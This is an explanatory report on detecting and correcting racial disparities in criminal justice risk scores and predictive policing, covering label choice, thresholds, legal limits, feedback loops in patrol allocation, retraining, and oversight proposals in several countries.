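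People who write in different dialects also tend to write about different subjects, so Hofmann and colleagues added unrelated tweets to their translated pairs. A new name may also suggest a different social class, and a translated statement may sound calmer or more formal than the original. If the address and the rest of the file reveal someone's race, changing only the name may have little effect on a model that relies heavily on race. The agency therefore also needs to compare scores between groups using the unaltered documents.

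## What to change when a test fails, and how to retrain

An agency that finds a gap between groups should trace its cause before changing anything, because moving a cut-off does not correct a misleading label, and a new label will not help if the agency acts too harshly on accurate scores.

| What the tests found | Remedy to try | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label depends heavily on what police or staff do | Predict an outcome that depends less on them | The new outcome may be rarer, so training needs more people |
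| One input carries unequal recording | Count it differently, adjust it or drop it | The model may lose real information about behaviour |
| Several models are equally accurate | Choose the one with the smallest gap | Developers need time and fresh test data |
| The cut-off puts a burden on too many people | Move it, or limit the decisions that the score can affect | The agency misses more people who reoffend |
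| No version passes | Stop using the system | The agency needs another way to decide |

### Changing the label or an input

The best measured result for a new label comes from the hospital system that used cost to represent need. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost. Among patients with the same score, the new label cut the gap in chronic illnesses between Black and White patients by 84%.

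Courts can often find a label that fits the decision better, even though they have no record of offending as good as a hospital's record of illness. The New York research tool that Picard and colleagues built predicts any re-arrest within two years. Only 36% of the re-arrested defendants were re-arrested before their case ended, so nearly two-thirds of the positive labels describe something that pretrial detention could not have prevented. Since New York judges could set bail only to make sure defendants returned to court, a missed court date before the case ended would have been a better label.

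A narrower label leaves fewer positive cases to learn from. Picard and colleagues chose a two-year period partly because longer periods make predictions more stable. With Skeem and Lowenkamp's federal data, a developer who switched the label from any new arrest to arrest for violence would need about four times as many people to get the same number of positive cases.

A small change to an input can also change a person's risk category. The New York tool gives 14 points to a 22-year-old man with no record, which is moderate risk. One misdemeanour conviction in the past three years adds 3 points and makes him moderate-high risk. If police in his neighbourhood arrest people for conduct that officers elsewhere ignore, that conviction may reflect local policing more than his behaviour. An agency could drop the points for recent misdemeanours and keep the single point for having any conviction,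 which would leave him at 15 and still in the moderate category. It could also adjust the input statistically, as Sharma proposes. Either way, it should refit the model and repeat every test, because refitting may shift some of the lost weight to other inputs.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers usually build many versions of a model and keep the most accurate. If several are almost equally accurate, they can choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. In Höltgen and Oliver's job-training models, for example, leaving out gender narrowed the gap with almost no loss of AUC.

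When a developer picks the model with the smallest measured gap, that gap will look smaller than it really is, because the model was chosen partly for luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically appear to have a gap of about 6 points. Errors are usually related when developers test every model on the same people, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The agency should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on people whose data wasn't used to choose it.

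The organization using the system has to decide before retraining which gap it wants to reduce and how much accuracy it will give up. Otherwise a vendor could test a dozen measures and report the one on which its product did best.

### Changing the threshold or the use of the score

Picard and colleagues used their New York data to simulate what different detention rules would have done in 2015. Each rule's false positive rate here is the share of people with no new arrest whom it would have detained.

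| Rule | Detained: Black | Detained: Hispanic | Detained: white | False positive rate: Black | False positive rate: Hispanic | False positive rate: white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% | 21% | 19% | 17% |
| Detain the two highest of five risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| Detain only the highest category | 22% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
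| Detain the two highest categories, but only for violent felony or domestic violence charges | 13% | 14% | 13% | 16% | 16% | 14% |

Their text and chart differ by 2 points on two of the judges' false positive rates, and the table follows the text.

Detaining only defendants in the highest category would have jailed about 7,800 fewer Black defendants than the judges did. Based on the published rates, the rule would still have detained nearly as many of the people who were later re-arrested, about 35% compared with a little under 40% for the judges, who jailed many more people overall.

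But the stricter rule would have increased the relative disparity, detaining Black defendants 2.2 times as often as white defendants, compared with 1.4 times under the judges. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the agency cares more about how many people it jails or how evenly it chooses them. The agency should report both the number of people detained and the disparity.

The rule that also considers the charge looks best, since it would have halved detention and nearly equalised it. Picard and colleagues recommend this kind of approach, but their false positive rates for it are hard to believe. If the rule detained 13% of all white defendants and 14% of those who were not re-arrested, only about 20% of the white defendants it detained would have been re-arrested. In the tool's two highest categories, the re-arrest rates for white defendants were 47% and about 70%. People facing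 violent charges may be re-arrested less often than others with the same score, but a difference that large needs an explanation. A court should recalculate the results from its own data before copying the rule.

The simulations also assume that judges follow each rule exactly. Judges who can depart from a rule may do so more often for one group, so an agency that changes a threshold has to compare judges' actual decisions across groups as well as the scores.

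### Legal limits on using race in a remedy

An agency could instead set a different cut-off for each group. In the earlier example, the false positive rate was 11% for group C and 33% for group D. To bring group D's rate down to 11%, the agency would have to stop flagging 333 of the 500 members with a 60% risk, and 200 of those 333 would reoffend. It would still flag everyone in group C with a 60% risk.

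US law makes it very difficult for a court or police force to use such a remedy. When government treats people differently by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored method. In 2023 the Supreme Court used that standard to strike down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Picard and colleagues say race-specific risk models appear to conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and they ask how a court would define each defendant's race. In employment, a 1991 statute expressly forbids using different cut-off scores by race or sex.

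Although it concerned employment law, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) suggests that comparing models before anyone receives a score is safer than discarding scores afterwards. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled for the candidates who lost their chance of promotion, saying that the city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable for disparate impact if it used the results. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for people of every race.

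Federal pressure to look for disparate impact has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin removing them. In December 2025, the Justice Department deleted such rules from its regulations for organisations it funds, which include many police forces and courts. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private individuals from suing under those rules, so the change removed the main way of enforcing them.

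Neither action repealed an act of Congress. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under the employment statute, and some states have their own rules. An agency can also still choose a better label, a less unequal input or a higher cut-off that applies to everyone. These remedies are easier to defend because two people with the same record still get the same result.

EU law is stricter about unequal effects but also limits preferences for a group. The directive on data processing by police and criminal courts prohibits profiling that results in discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnicity. In areas such as employment, EU countries may compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. The EU's Court of Justice has rejected hiring rules that automatically prefer women over equally qualified men, but it accepted a preference that left room to assess each candidate individually.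 A separate cut-off for each group works automatically, so it would probably face the same objection.

In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, concluded that using race or nationality directly in a profile would be lawful only in very exceptional cases, even if the profile is intended to help people. It also warned that an agency might later use such a profile to punish people, for example because its staff have lost track of how colleagues use the data.

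### How a system can create its own evidence

After correcting a model, an agency will eventually retrain it on newer records. By then, the system's recommendations will have influenced which events staff see. The problem is clearest in predictive policing, where software uses past incidents to recommend where officers patrol.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent it with an urn of coloured balls. Applied to North and South, their model works like this:

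1. Put one ball in the urn for each crime that police have recorded, in one colour for North and another for South.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the only patrol to that area and put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of that colour.

The area without a patrol adds nothing to the record, however much crime occurs there.

Suppose an officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either place, but the police start with 60 records from South and 30 from North. South will get two-thirds of the patrols at first, and therefore about two-thirds of the new records. South's long-run share of the records follows a beta distribution determined by the starting numbers. Its average is 67%, and in 95% of runs it falls between about 57% and 76%. New data never correct the original imbalance, because the patrols that collect them are split the same way.

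If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Let the chance of discovering a crime be 11% in South and 10% in North, and let s be South's share of patrols. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from South is:

11s / (11s + 10(1 − s))

When s is 50%, this is 52.4%, so South gains slightly more than its current share, which brings it more patrols and more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that South eventually gets all the patrols, although allocating them in proportion to crime would give it only 52.4%.

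Patrols can take a very long time to shift to South. Each time North's record grows tenfold, South's grows about 12.6-fold. If the areas began with long and equal records, North's would have to grow several billion-fold before South got 90% of the patrols. The shift is much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old data, which gives each new record more weight.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures from Oakland, California. Police had 609 historical records from the area with the most recorded incidents and 7 from another, randomly chosen area. Estimates of drug use implied much closer rates of 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to these rates would have sent 61% of them to the first area. In the simulation, where each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the first area was receiving all the patrols within 1,000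 days.

### Reported crimes weaken the loop

Most crimes enter police records because someone reports them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses made about 80% of reports and police at the scene made about 6%. Residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby, so records of their reports are less affected by where the software sends officers.

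In the urn model, let w be the weight given to crimes that officers discover and 1 − w the weight given to those that residents report. South's share then settles at the value of s that satisfies:

s = 11(1 − w + ws) / [11(1 − w + ws) + 10(1 − w + w(1 − s))]

When discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, s is 53.6%, compared with the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives 66%, compared with the correct 61%. Ensign and colleagues are right that using reports does not remove the feedback loop entirely, but in these examples it reduces a complete takeover to errors of 1.2 and 5 percentage points.

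This calculation assumes that residents of both areas report the same share of crimes. If residents report 30% of crimes in North and 60% in South, South will get two-thirds of the patrols even when w is zero and there is no loop.

### Weighting records by the chance of a patrol

Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovered crime a weight of 1 divided by the probability that police would patrol that area. Suppose that over 1,000 days, officers visit South 90% of the time and North 10%, and discover a crime on one visit in five in both places:

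| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 100 | 900 |
| Crimes discovered | 20 | 180 |
| Weight for each crime | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 |
| Weighted crimes | 200 | 200 |

They test an equivalent method that discards records at random. If South gets 90% of the patrols, the agency discards 90% of the records of crimes officers discover there and 10% of those from North, which leaves about 18 records from each area. The agency keeps all reports from residents, because patrols did not produce them.

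In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right shares. Ensign and colleagues then applied the method to a version of PredPol, a commercial product that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, raises the chance of another nearby. The software's allocations had varied wildly between runs, but with the correction they fluctuated noisily around the correct share. The method changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code.

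Applying the weights requires knowing the probability of a patrol in each place, which means logging what the software recommended and where officers actually went. Every area must also get some patrols, since no weight can recover information from a place that officers never visit. If officers rarely visit an area, its estimate will depend on a few heavily weighted incidents. In the table, one more discovery in North adds 10 weighted crimes.

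The correction accounts for how often officers visit, but not for what they do there. If they stop everyone in South and ignore the same conduct in North, a visit to South will still produce more records. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports both match true crime rates, and acknowledge that their solution might fail without that assumption. The model also leaves out any crime that patrols prevent. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, has similar limits. It applies one average reporting rate to every neighbourhood, and warns that the direction of the bias could reverse in longer simulations.

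### Evidence from predictive policing

The Oakland figures come from a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016). They ran a version of PredPol on the city's drug crime records and compared the areas it targeted with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The survey suggested that drug use was similar across racial groups, but the software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they added the extra crimes that officers would discover in the targeted areas, the software's predictions became more concentrated on those areas.

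PredPol's developers replied that police used the real product to predict property crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, not drug offences. That is a good answer to the claim that the simulation describes the product in use. The simulation is still relevant to other systems, because any agency that trains on arrests for drugs or public-order offences is using data that depend on where officers go.

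A field trial in Los Angeles tested the product more directly by giving officers maps from either the software or police analysts on randomly chosen days. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests between the two conditions. Random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong, but independent replication would be valuable because Brantingham helped found PredPol. The trial shows that the software did not noticeably change the existing pattern of arrests. That pattern may have been unequal under both conditions, since analysts also worked from past crime records.

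Using only victims' reports introduces a different problem, because reporting rates vary between districts. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using survey data on how many residents of each district had been victims and how many had told the police. A prediction model trained on reported crime placed some hot spots in districts where people reported more, instead of in districts with high crime and low reporting. Residents of the districts it missed would get too little protection, while others would get more policing than their crime rates justified.

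Police decisions made after a crime is reported can widen such differences. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* describes research in Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Before retraining, an agency can look for areas whose reports differ from those of otherwise similar areas, as *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, for example with a victim survey, but it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

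### Retraining a risk score

A similar loop can form in probation. Suppose that 20% of each of two groups, A and B, reoffend, and that officers detect 30% of reoffending under ordinary supervision and 60% under close supervision. If an old score places all of group B under close supervision and all of group A under ordinary supervision, the new records will show reoffending rates of 12% for group B and 6% for group A. A model retrained on those records will repeat the old score's mistake of rating group B as higher risk, even if police have stopped treating the groups differently.

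To break the loop, the service could choose some people at random from each group and supervise them equally, whatever their scores. With 500 people from each group under close supervision, it would expect about 60 recorded reoffences in each, or 12%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This is an ethical problem if close supervision is a burden. Assigning the random sample to ordinary supervision avoids that problem, but may leave some high-risk people with less oversight. A cheaper option is to train only on outcomes that officers cannot easily influence, such as offences that victims report.

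When a high score brings help, a retrained model can underestimate risk. If housing support cuts reoffending among high-risk people from 40% to 20%, the new records will make them look like people with a 20% risk. The retrained model may then stop recommending the support that lowered the rate. The agency therefore needs to record who received help and estimate what would have happened without it.

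Anyone retraining a bail score also has to allow for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's method can help estimate.

Each record should show the model version, the score, the decision and any supervision or help that followed. Without this, a developer cannot tell a change in behaviour from a change in what the agency did. A retrained model should pass the same group comparisons as a new one before it replaces the old version, because retraining may have undone an earlier correction.

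The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### Who checks, and when to stop

The Law Commission of Ontario published *AI in Criminal Justice* in October 2026, the result of a project that heard from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). Its 29 recommendations include provincial legislation, a public register of AI systems and a dedicated supervisory body. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the commission also wants mandatory impact assessments, continuous auditing and more money for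 legal aid lawyers to challenge AI evidence.

Continuous auditing helps with retraining because a system that passed its tests at launch can fail them later. But an audit changes little unless the agency has decided in advance which results require action, and has a contract that lets it inspect and alter the model. In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) advises agencies to require independent validation instead of relying on vendors' claims. A UK parliamentary committee found that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that those organisations are often less able to prevent harm (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

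In May 2026 the Dutch Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme went further, urging the government to end current and planned uses of data-driven profiling, which uses data to select groups of people for extra scrutiny. Its reasons include past scandals in which tax officials used nationality when checking childcare benefits and the student finance agency disproportionately checked students with a migration background. It also argues that agencies seldom prove that profiling works better than the alternatives. The commission says that before resuming any profiling, the government must show that the profile is necessary and has no directly or indirectly discriminatory effect.

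The commission recommends checking people at random or checking everyone. Random checks make selection independent of group membership and provide unbiased data about who breaks the rules, as random tax audits do in the United States. They may find fewer cases, depending on how well the profile worked. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent but 6% of those a profile selects are, 1,000 random checks will find about 20 cases instead of 60. An agency that never measured its profile's success rate cannot know whether random checks would find fewer cases.

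Random selection can sensibly replace a system that chooses whom to inspect. It cannot replace a bail or parole score, because a judge has to decide about every defendant and should not do so by lottery. A court that stops using a score returns to human judgement, which in New York meant detaining 31% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. That disparity doesn't justify keeping a tool that has failed its tests, but the court should apply the same tests to whatever replaces it. The Dutch probation service faced this choice between a score and human judgement when it paused OxRec.

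The Dutch commission also wants a central regulator to test profiles before agencies use them. Each agency now judges its own system, so nobody sees when several systems select the same people. A tax office, a benefits agency and the police could each consider a small disparity acceptable, while residents of one neighbourhood are repeatedly checked by all three.

In June 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) asked the Dutch parliament to call on the government to carry out the recommendations. The government said it would respond to the recommendations together with the final report of the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. In that report, the commission again called for an end to profiling.
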